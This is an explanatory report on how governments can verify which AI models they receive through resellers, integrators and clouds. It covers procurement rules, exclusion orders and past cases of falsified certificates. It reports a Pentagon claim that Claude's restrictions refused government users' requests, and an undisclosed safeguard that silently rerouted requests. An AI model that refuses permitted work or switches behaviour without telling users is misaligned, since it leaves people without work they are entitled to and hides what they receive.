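# Verifying what governments receive when they buy AI through resellers and integrators

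## What does a government buy when it buys AI through an intermediary?

A small number of companies train the large AI models that governments use, but agencies often sign their contracts with a different firm. That firm may be a reseller, which sells another company's product, usually unchanged, or an integrator, which builds a system from its own and other companies' components. In either case, a cloud host commonly runs the model on its computers. An "intermediary" is any firm between the model's developer and the government buyer.

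Buying AI through an intermediary is close to standard for government agencies in the United States. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, lists on its *Buy SI* page the AI products that agencies can order ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI). On November 25, 2026, the entries for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all carried the instruction "Contact reseller". The page gives product names, such as Claude Enterprise, but no model versions. An agency that follows the instruction typically gets a login, or an address to which its software sends requests, while the model stays on somebody else's machines. The agency has paid for a named model but receives only answers, and it cannot easily confirm that the named model produced them.

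### One purchase along the chain

In this invented example, a benefits agency wants software that reads claimants' pay slips, medical letters and tenancy agreements and answers caseworkers' questions about them. A reseller sells it a benefits-document assistant "built on Model A". An integrator assembled the assistant, and the model runs on a third firm's cloud. Model A's developer has published a report on its safety tests, and the reseller attached that report to its offer.

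| Party | What it adds | What it can see | Who it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and tests Model A, sets the terms of use | Its own weights and test results, perhaps none of the agency's traffic | Cloud host, integrator |
| Cloud host | Computers and a running copy of Model A | Which model each request calls, and sometimes the contents | Developer, integrator |
| Integrator | The application, its instructions and documents, the choice of model version | Nearly everything except the host's machines and the developer's records | Host, developer, reseller |
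| Reseller | A ready-made government contract, ordering, invoices, sometimes training | Offer documents and bills | Integrator, agency |
| Agency | Case documents and users | The answers | Reseller |

The reseller is the prime contractor here, so it holds the contract with the government and answers for its subcontractors, but it knows less than any other supplier about what is running.

*Data protection*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains why developers can see so little of how their models are used on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS rents out other companies' models. A developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS operates. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot read the logs, prompts or answers. If Model A ran under such an arrangement and the agency asked its developer whether the model had answered a particular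 question last Tuesday, the developer could not look it up.

Who can see an agency's prompts and outputs can also change within months. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers could use that model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days. Under the newer rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS passes nothing to the developer and does any human review itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it still keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, though some customers are exempt until the end of 2026, and it keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. An agency's ability to reconstruct a disputed answer would therefore depend on which model the integrator had picked and how quickly the agency asked.

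On Bedrock, the seller depends on the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as sold by Anthropic, on Anthropic's terms, and Alibaba's Qwen models as sold by AWS. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the customer is whoever holds the account. In the hypothetical purchase, that is the integrator, and the agency is one of the integrator's "Users". The customer gets the service "as is", may not resell it without Anthropic's approval, and for most claims can recover no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. A large integrator may negotiate better terms, but the agency takes no part in that negotiation.

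The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues on behalf of federal contractors that most of them only integrate or use another company's model, and lack the access or leverage to make its developer cooperate. The Coalition wanted lighter duties in a planned GSA contract clause, so it had an incentive to describe its members as powerless. But the description is fair for a firm on the standard terms just described.

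### Why governments buy this way, and what OneGov changes

Governments buy through intermediaries partly because it is faster. The Multiple Award Schedule is a GSA contracting platform on which sellers have already agreed terms with the government. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) noted that without it, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms. A reseller on the schedule can take an order for a product even if its maker has never dealt with a government.

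Security approval has the same effect. GSA requires cloud providers to have an authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud security, or to be in the process of getting one, and it advises agencies to reuse approvals from other agencies. A model on an approved cloud is therefore far easier to buy than the same model on its developer's own servers, if those lack approval. Somebody also has to connect the model to the agency's case files, provide security-cleared staff and train the caseworkers, and few developers want to do that for every agency. GSA accepts that this help has value but is less sure about its price. Mondaq reported that in January 2026 GSA formally asked resellers to justify their markups and raised the possibility of extra controls on high ones.

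Through OneGov, which it launched in April 2025, GSA is trying to contract with original manufacturers instead of resellers. It negotiates prices and terms for the whole government with the manufacturer, which for AI is usually the developer, and the manufacturer becomes the prime contractor. Lawrence Hale, a GSA acquisition official, explained in FedScoop's *GSA plans to ‘flip’ the role of tech resellers with OneGov strategy* that when a reseller holds the contract and the product has a fault, "we can't go directly to the publisher". He also doubted that it was fair to hold a small business responsible for vulnerabilities in a major manufacturer's software.

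The reversal has happened in some cases. FedScoop's *GSA leaders on OneGov* gives the example of the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, which signed with AWS as prime contractor while the integrator GDIT worked as AWS's subcontractor. For the big AI models, the reversal is mostly still to come. GSA's *OneGov IT* calls the routing of early offers through resellers "an intentional transition period". Newer agreements let agencies choose how to buy. In September 2026, GSA announced that agencies can order ChatGPT directly, through resellers or on cloud marketplaces. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) dates that contract to October 2026.

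A direct contract helps a government verify a delivery because the developer then has to answer the government's questions. However, that contract covers the developer's own product, and the integrator's work around it may fall under a separate contract. Federal rules also let an agency authorise its contractor to order from OneGov on its behalf, in which case the integrator again deals with the developer. Sometimes the "manufacturer" is itself an intermediary, as with Perplexity, which has its own OneGov agreement for a product that runs several leading AI models.

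### What lies behind the words "built on Model A"

The phrase describes only one layer of the delivered system. At least seven layers determine how the system behaves, and each can change while the login page looks the same.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, make up a model. They change when the developer releases a new version, and a cloud deployment can move to that version automatically. On Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for American public bodies, a customer can set a deployment to upgrade when a new default version appears or when the old version expires. The customer can also turn automatic upgrades off, but then the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the version. Microsoft announces a new default at least two weeks ahead and emails retirement notices to the owners and contributors of the cloud subscription. In the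 invented purchase, those emails go to the integrator, so the agency hears of the change only if the integrator forwards them.

Fine-tuning and quantization change a model without any new release. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. The integrator might train Model A on last year's case files so that it stops misreading pay slips, and in the process also change its answers about tenancies. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but may reduce its quality. Whoever runs the model can quantize it overnight, and its answers will probably still read fluently.

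Two more layers, the system prompt and document retrieval, belong to the application. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application places ahead of every question. In document retrieval, the application searches a store of texts, here the benefits rules, and adds the relevant passages to the request. The integrator can edit either layer in minutes. If it adds an instruction to keep answers short, the assistant may stop mentioning exceptions to a rule. If it loads last year's manual, the assistant will give wrong answers even with the right model. Integrators also have a commercial reason to keep these layers hidden. The Coalition counts general-purpose prompt engineering and retrieval designs among the intellectual property that contractors want to protect.

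Claude Fable 5 is a documented example of both filters and routing. A filter checks requests or answers and stops some of them, and routing decides which of several models gets a request. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when Fable 5's biology filter is triggered, the request goes to a different and less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Two months earlier, such requests went to Opus 4.8, according to a company announcement quoted by WinBuzzer (2026). The model behind some answers therefore changed over the summer, while the product was still called Fable 5. In the same announcement, the company apologized that a related safeguard, aimed at people suspected of using Fable's answers to train rival models, had until then operated without users being notified.

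Anthropic's own apps now show a notice when they switch models, but developers who use the model through its API have to set up switching themselves, according to Anthropic's support pages. In Anthropic's sample code, a single line specifies the substitute model. In the benefits assistant, the integrator would therefore choose the substitute and decide whether to tell the caseworker about a switch. The checks cover files the model reads as well as what the user types, so a claimant's medical letter could conceivably send a routine question to a different model.

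### Four claims a buyer may want checked

An agency that asks "is this really Model A?" may mean any of four questions, and a yes to one leaves the others mostly unanswered.

Identity concerns which model is answering. Lineage concerns which earlier models and data went into that model. Even if the assistant runs on the genuine Model A, Model A may be a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from a developer the agency is not allowed to buy from. Testing concerns which version somebody examined, and how. The developer's safety report in the reseller's offer covers Model A as it left the developer, without the integrator's prompt, documents or fine-tuning, and perhaps before quantization. Constancy concerns whether the system is still the one the agency accepted. A delivery can pass every check on its first day and fail this one in the third month,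 after an automatic upgrade that nobody at the agency knew about.

### Fraud, error and permitted change

If the assistant's answers get worse in that third month, one possible cause is model substitution, which means serving a different or altered model in place of the one promised. If the integrator knowingly bills for Model A and runs something cheaper, that is fraud. Under newer federal price terms, agencies pay for Claude and ChatGPT by the token, a fragment of text that providers count to measure use, so an intermediary that charges for an expensive model and serves a cheaper one keeps the difference. Buyers may also struggle to check how many tokens they used. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner's complaint that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens.

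The cause may just as well be an honest mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three separate bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The faults were in the systems around the model, including those that route requests and compile software for the chips (InfoQ, 2025). Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. An agency three contracts away, with a few hundred caseworkers, would have had much less information than Anthropic had about its own service.

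It is also possible that nobody did anything wrong. The integrator may have left automatic upgrades on, and the host, after due notice, may have moved the deployment to a newer version that handles tenancy agreements badly. All of these cases look the same to the caseworker. Testing the answers may show that something changed, but to learn whether anyone broke a promise, the agency has to check what was promised. The phrase "Built on Model A" doesn't specify a version or the precision of the weights, and it doesn't limit fine-tuning or routing. Under that wording, an integrator that replaced version 1 with version 2 could argue that it had delivered what it sold, and it would probably be right.

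## Do governments know which models are inside the products they already use?

Some products carry the name of the model inside them, but many don't, which is a problem when a government decides to remove one developer's models. The US government made that decision twice in 2026. In March, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from military systems. In October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order to remove the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from civilian agencies. Both orders covered models inside other companies' products. Neither department appears to have had a list of those products, so agencies and contractors had to search for them.

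Both departments relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government bar a supplier or product from federal purchasing on security grounds. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, a council of agencies recommends orders, which the Director of National Intelligence can issue for intelligence agencies, DHS for civilian agencies and the Pentagon for defence. The first order, in 2025, concerned Acronis, which makes backup and security software. The Act also lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases, and the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic.

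### How Claude came to be inside military systems

Claude reached the Pentagon by at least two routes. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that Palantir would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies inside its AI platform, running on AWS's computers. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract directly with the Pentagon. Under that contract, Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

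The route through Palantir is harder to trace because an analyst using a Palantir product sees Palantir's screens, and the invoice normally carries Palantir's name. The best-known case is Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

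Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by late November.

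Amodei's answer is not surprising, since a developer can presumably see no more of a classified network than of Amazon Bedrock. A government therefore can't rely on the developer to say where a model is running or what it did there. Only whoever operates Maven and keeps its logs might be able to reconstruct Claude's part in the strike.

### The designation and the court cases

The dispute was over Anthropic's terms of use, which barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused on February 26. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court record, Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information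 officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and no later than September 2, 180 days after the order.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on Claude, for reasons Judge Gregory Katsas set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon said that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also said that a dispute over whether the terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way had left officials unsure that the model would work when they needed it. Anthropic answered that Congress wrote the law at issue against hostile states and saboteurs, and that an American company with openly stated terms is neither. It also argued that the government was retaliating against it for its views.

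Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under a defence procurement statute was unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) compares the rulings. The D.C. Circuit majority applied the test of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", whereas the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, fears that ordinary licence terms can now make a supplier a security risk, a concern Judge Henderson largely shared.

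Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was apparently still in force then. It applies only to Pentagon purchases, and contractors may use Claude in their commercial work.

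FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. Judge Lin counted this against the government. FedScoop also found on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, that the Federal Communications Commission, a civilian agency not bound by the exclusion, had ordered Claude from the reseller Carahsoft in May and July. A journalist could find those orders because the commission had bought Claude under its own name. The same search would not have found Claude bought as part of Palantir software.

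### What contractors had to look for, and certify

The main search duty is in FAR 52.204-30, a clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Mayer Brown sets out its steps. A contractor must check SAM.gov for new FASCSA orders at least every three months. If an order could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it gave the government anything from the excluded source or used anything from that source while performing the contract. It then has three business days to report what it finds and ten to report how it will fix the problem. The prime contractor must pass the clause down to all its subcontractors. A firm can ask for a waiver for a particular programme.

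A firm's certification duties depended on whether it already held a contract. Under a companion provision, FAR 52.204-29, a bidder represents by submitting an offer that it has made a reasonable inquiry and is not proposing anything that an applicable order forbids, except what it discloses. A firm with an existing contract signs no such statement under 52.204-30, but it searches for forbidden items and reports any it finds. Mayer Brown still advised contractors to prepare for certifications and for questions from government customers and prime contractors, including on contracts that the designation did not strictly cover.

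The clause may not have applied automatically to the Anthropic designation. Its definition of a FASCSA order refers to orders that the three issuing bodies make through the council process, and the Pentagon had acted under the separate power of an agency head. Mayer Brown took the cautious reading and told contractors to make the inquiry anyway. The clause may also be retired, because DHS's interim version of the overhauled purchasing rules lists 52.204-30 among the clauses replaced by a consolidated one, which keeps the prohibition on excluded products.

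The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information the firm already has, and does not require an internal or outside audit. Suppose an order excluded the developer of a model that a subcontractor had built into the benefits-document assistant to translate foreign letters. The reseller would check its offer documents and bills, find only "Model A", and truthfully report nothing. The integrator might do the same if the subcontractor had sold it "translation" and never mentioned a model. The subcontractor knows which model it used, but the clause binds it only if somebody passed the clause down, and it must also notice the order. If either step fails, the agency keeps the excluded model even though the reseller and the integrator both answered truthfully.

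In another respect the duty is very broad, because it covers products "used during contract performance". It can apply when a programmer uses Claude to write code for a system that contains no AI. In the three-day report, the contractor must also identify the item by brand and by the kind of model number manufacturers put on parts. That works for a router, but an AI product can keep its name and part number while the model behind it changes.

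Little is public about how firms searched for Claude in their work. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* describes contractors "scrambling" to learn whether they could use Anthropic's tools, or deliver them to the government at any tier of a contract. Mayer Brown sensibly advised contractors to inventory every use of Claude in government work, look for replacements and document what a switch would cost. Neither source reports what any firm found.

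A firm checking where it uses Claude would probably start with its invoices, account keys and network logs. Calls sent straight to Anthropic should show up in all three. Calls through Bedrock go to an AWS address and appear on an AWS bill, so someone has to read the line items to find them. If the firm has bought a product whose vendor calls Claude from the vendor's own servers, the firm's records may contain no trace of Claude, and it can only find out by asking the vendor.

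### The DeepSeek order

DHS announced its order in a Federal Register notice on October 20, 2026, with the signed text, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, as an appendix. The news site Bot Mutiny quotes both at length in *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, and must take them off approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove what they already have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or the systems for the most closely held intelligence. Under the rules in the eCFR, it also does not cover private firms, except as federal contractors and subcontractors.

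To get an exception, an agency must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides. Bot Mutiny says the order was originally released on July 24, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the letter to June 26. If the 60 days ran from either date, they ended before the notice appeared. Agencies may have received the order in the summer, but a supplier that first read about it in October would have been too late to help its customer apply.

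Earlier restrictions on DeepSeek were simpler to carry out. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and some American agencies had blocked it on their own initiative. An IT department can block a website or an app quickly. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a supplier can download one, run it on an American cloud and sell it under a new name without sending any requests to China. A network block would miss that product. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge.

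### What could "developed using DeepSeek implementations" mean?

Neither "developed using" nor "implementations" has an obvious technical meaning, and the available accounts of the order don't define the phrase. The table lists seven ways a supplier might have used DeepSeek, with a judgment on each.

| What the supplier did | What remains in the product | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends requests to DeepSeek's own service | The live model, and a flow of data to China | Yes |
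| Runs downloaded DeepSeek weights elsewhere | The original weights | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tunes those weights | Altered weights | Very probably |
| Trains a different model on DeepSeek's answers | Learned behaviour, no DeepSeek weights | Unclear |
| Has DeepSeek write some of the product's code | Perhaps some of that code | Unclear |
| Runs another firm's model with DeepSeek's open-source software | DeepSeek code, no DeepSeek model | Unclear |
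| Compares its own model with DeepSeek in tests | Nothing | Probably not |

In February 2025 the AI company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to undo Chinese censorship. An agency using R1 1776 would not find it by searching its product lists for "DeepSeek", but the agency would still be running weights that came mostly from DeepSeek, and "developed using" seems a fair description of them.

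Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a harder case. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it trained on answers from R1. The order presumably covers these under any reading, because they are DeepSeek products. If an American company trained its own copy of Llama on R1's answers, it would get a similar model that contained nothing from DeepSeek except what Llama had learned from those answers. In ordinary English, the company would have developed that model using DeepSeek. But people have also posted many DeepSeek answers on the web, where other developers' data collection picks them up. On the loosest reading, most new models would have been developed using DeepSeek to some degree, and their developers couldn't say how much. Tests that compare two models can sometimes reveal such a relationship, but somebody first has to decide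 which relationships the order covers.

The word "implementations" is also a problem, because programmers often use it to mean code that carries out a method. DeepSeek has published such code, including FlashMLA and DeepGEMM, which speed up the calculations inside language models. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can use this code. Under this reading, the order could cover a server that runs only American models, though DHS probably did not mean that.

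The broadest reading of the phrase would include test comparisons. A developer that chooses one of two designs because it outperformed DeepSeek has, in a sense, used DeepSeek in development. Developers routinely compare their models with rivals', so this reading would cover much of the industry without making anyone safer.

DHS's stated reasons offer some guidance on what the order covers. Two of them, that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that its apps collect users' data, apply to products that call DeepSeek's own service. A third, that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", also applies to downloaded and fine-tuned weights. None of the three clearly applies to a model that only learned from DeepSeek's answers. Bot Mutiny notes that the order does not cite the security agencies' September advisory on distillation, though the advisory's complaint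 was that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The most sensible reading is probably that the order covers only products that contain DeepSeek's weights or call its service. A supplier that has to sign a representation would be wise to get CISA to confirm this reading in writing.

### What a searchable record would have needed to contain

A product name and a contract number were enough to find the communications commission's orders for Claude. To find Claude inside Maven, or a renamed DeepSeek, an agency would have needed an entry for every model that each product can call, including substitutes that receive a request only when a filter blocks the usual model. Each entry would need the developer's legal name, because both orders extend to affiliates, and the name of the supplier that put the model there, so the agency knows whom to ask. For open-weight models, it should also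 hold a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file that stays the same if the file is renamed. Fine-tuning changes the checksum, so the entry has to name the parent model as well.

The record should also include versions and dates. An agency that knows only what is running now can obey a removal order. But an investigator who wants to know which model was running in Maven on the day of the Minab strike needs the history, and so does a contractor that has to report what it supplied last year.

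DHS worried mostly about where data goes, so the entry should show who runs the model, in which country, and which companies receive the prompts. With that information, an agency could have shut off products that called DeepSeek's own servers on the first day, then dealt with those using copies on American clouds, which may need a replacement or an exception. The Pentagon objected to what Claude refused to do and what the contract prohibited, not to where Claude ran. To find other products with the same problem, it would have needed each developer's usage restrictions in the record, including any that an integrator had accepted on the Pentagon's behalf.

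The record would also have to distinguish between using a model to answer users, to write code, to produce training data, and only for comparison in tests. Once suppliers have given this information, an agency can apply whatever meaning DHS eventually gives to "developed using" without writing to all of them again. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, could hold much of this information if suppliers fill it in honestly and update it when a model changes.

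Each entry should show who provided the information, when, and whether anyone checked it. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer. Under the reasonable-inquiry rule, a firm that has looked thoroughly and a firm that has no information can both report nothing, and a contracting officer can't tell them apart. If the second firm had to write "unknown", the officer would at least know where to look first.

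The government would need its own copy of these records. If every prime contractor keeps its records privately, the next exclusion order will start with the same round of letters down the supply chain. But a complete list of the models inside military systems would help an attacker, so the Pentagon would probably have to classify its copy, and many of the contractors who do the searching could then not consult it.

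## How did false certificates and counterfeit goods get past military buyers?

A record of the models inside a product helps only if the supplier fills it in truthfully. Military buyers have faced this problem for decades with metal and electronics, where they often rely on a supplier's certificate because they can't afford to repeat the test themselves. One foundry sent the US Navy false certificates for about 30 years before anybody noticed.

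### Steel for submarine hulls

Bradken is the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings, which shipbuilders use to make submarine hulls. The Navy required steel strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. According to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified results to hide failed tests on more than 240 productions of steel. These were about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines.

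The Navy bought the castings through prime contractors, which the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Bradken names as General Dynamics Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls. Bradken billed the shipbuilders for the steel as meeting the military specification, and they billed the Navy on the same basis. The shipbuilders apparently added no test that could have exposed the fraud.

In May 2017 a laboratory employee found that somebody had altered the test cards. Investigators found no evidence that Bradken's managers had known before then. The company told the Navy about the cards but then suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud. It later admitted that these misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. In 2020 it paid $10.9 million to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*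 (2020). By February 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million on the problem, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work to assess the parts and the risk to the submarines.

Thomas went to prison for 30 months. The judge called her offence "a crime of pride and ego" and said Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. An engineer at an integrator could easily reason the same way about a cheaper, quantized copy of Model A, deciding that it seems just as good and that there is no need to tell the customer.

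### Aluminium for rockets

Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company, made aluminium extrusions, lengths of metal pushed through a shaped die. Some went into frangible joints, which explosives break apart so that sections of a rocket or missile can separate. Sapa certified that its metal met industry minimums for strength and for how far it stretched before breaking. A machine measures both by slowly pulling a small sample until it tears.

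In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), Sapa's parent company admitted to two schemes. From 1996 to 2006, a plant manager and other employees altered about 2,000 test results by hand, for instance by turning a 1 into a 7. From about 2002 to 2015, Dennis Balius, who ran the testing laboratory for most of that time, led a scheme that altered at least 4,126 more, mostly in the company's software. Balius wrote instructions for correcting typing errors in that software, and he and his technicians used them to "bump" failing results into passing ones. He also had technicians run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed and slow it down before customer visits and audits.

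In one order from 2002, testing by an independent laboratory did not protect the buyer because the laboratory reported to the seller, Sapa. Two batches of metal had failed, and Sapa had told its customer about the second failure. It made a third batch and sent four samples to the laboratory, which failed all four. Staff at the plant changed a 5 on the laboratory's form to an 8, covered another result with correction fluid, and issued certificates. Metal from that batch ended up with the Missile Defense Agency.

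Employees objected at least twice. Towards the end of the handwritten scheme, a plant worker told Balius, and later the quality-assurance manager, about the alterations. The quality-assurance manager replied that new software would soon make them impossible. In July 2014 a technician wrote to the main plant manager that staff had told him to "fake tests", that the results went out under his employee number, and that he expected to lose his job if quality management saw the email. The plant manager told the quality-assurance manager to speak to the technician, and the alterations continued.

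NASA's inspector general had already subpoenaed Sapa in April 2013. The company first produced black-and-white scans of the test forms, on which the changes were hard to see. When investigators asked for the originals in 2014, Sapa's own lawyers saw that some figures were in a different colour of ink; the plant manager who had altered them was colour-blind. The second scheme, in the software, continued while Sapa was investigating the first, until the company discovered it in the summer of 2015.

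Sapa made about $1.8 million in profit on the falsified orders. The Missile Defense Agency put the cost of replacing affected parts at $15.3 million, and NASA spent about $9 million, mostly on investigating how the metal had affected its rockets. The companies agreed to pay a total of $46 million, according to the Justice Department's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Balius received three years in prison. The Justice Department's *United States v. Hydro Extrusion Portland, INC., f/k/a Sapa Profiles, Inc* (2019) records that Sapa, by then renamed, pleaded guilty to mail fraud and received three years' probation.

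The largest and most disputed loss was of two NASA science satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011. Each was lost because the protective nose of its Taurus XL rocket failed to separate. NASA attributes both failures to Sapa's metal and puts the loss at more than $700 million. Sapa disputes this, and no court has decided it. The evidence that the metal caused the crashes is indirect. The investigators of the Glory failure had no wreckage, so they relied on simulations, telemetry and tests of other hardware. NASA later tested extrusions connected with a 2007 order, and they failed although Sapa's certificate showed a pass. The metal was clearly worse than certified, but nobody could recover the original computer data to see whether Balius's laboratory had altered the result on the certificate.

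### Counterfeits sold through resellers

Unlike Bradken and Sapa, which lied about their own products, the Florida businessman Onur Aksoy lied about another company's. Through at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay, he sold what looked like new Cisco networking equipment. The devices were typically older, cheaper models, some of them discarded, which counterfeiters in China had modified to resemble expensive ones. The Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) reports that the counterfeiters often added pirated Cisco software, as well as components to defeat the checks Cisco's software uses to authenticate hardware. A buyer who relied on the device's own identification would therefore have been misled.

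Customs and Cisco each knew a good deal about Aksoy, but what they knew evidently did not reach the people placing orders in time. Between 2014 and 2022, customs officers seized about 180 shipments on their way to his companies. He responded to some seizures with false paperwork under the name "Dave Durden" and often reordered from the same supplier. Cisco sent him seven letters demanding that he stop, and his lawyer passed on forged documents in reply to at least two. Investigators later found the equipment in military systems, including classified networks, flight simulators for the F-15 fighter and platforms supporting several other combat aircraft. The devices often failed, in some cases costing users tens of thousands of dollars. Aksoy's companies took in more than $100 million, and he agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution.

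The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested this kind of market using an invented company with a fictitious owner and staff. The company applied to join three websites where traders offer military-grade electronic parts. Two accepted it, and none of the three contacted its references. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes the 16 parts GAO bought. Seven were obsolete or rare. For another five, GAO specified manufacturing dates after the maker had stopped producing the part. It ordered the last four using part numbers that did not exist.

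Sellers supplied all 16 items. A laboratory examined the first 12 and judged every one "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. The result shows how easily a buyer who shops on price can receive only counterfeits, but not how common counterfeits are, because GAO had picked from the cheapest offers.

The laboratory's results for the seven obsolete parts also depended heavily on the choice of test. All seven passed a soldering test and six had the right dimensions, but all seven failed a careful visual inspection. On one chip, a solvent uncovered traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number.

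An agency could copy GAO's request for non-existent parts at almost no cost. It could ask several resellers to quote for a version of Model A that the developer never released and see which offer to supply it.

### The authorised-dealer rule

Congress acted before GAO published its final report. In December 2011, a month after GAO gave senators its preliminary findings, Congress passed section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012, which required the Pentagon to write rules against counterfeit electronics. The main purchasing clause, DFARS 252.246-7008, dates from 2016 and is part of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules.

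In its 2016 form, the clause ranks sources of supply. If the original maker still produces a part, or the maker or its authorised dealers have it in stock, the contractor must buy from them or from a supplier that buys only from them. If they can't supply the part, the contractor may use a supplier it has vetted itself, but is then responsible for the part's authenticity. If the contractor has to buy from anyone else, or can't confirm that a part is new, it must notify the government's contracting officer and then inspect, test and authenticate the part. A later GAO report similarly sorts the Pentagon's sources of supply by risk, following an aerospace industry standard.

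The contractor must also be able to trace each part from the original maker to the government's acceptance of the product. If a part can't be fully traced, it must be tested instead. Contractors must include the clause in their subcontracts, except those with the original maker. They also have a financial reason to look for counterfeits, because a related rule generally stops them from charging the government for replacing counterfeits unless they had an approved system for detecting them, bought through the permitted channels and reported the problem promptly.

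The rule is weakest for old equipment. Military aircraft fly for decades, while chip makers drop products after a few years, so repair depots often need parts that authorised dealers no longer stock. The rule also would not have stopped Bradken or Sapa, even if it had covered metal, because both sold products they made themselves. OneGov has a similar limit, because a direct contract with a model's developer removes the reseller's opportunity to cheat but still leaves the agency relying on what the developer reports about its own tests.

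### Software that nobody outside could check

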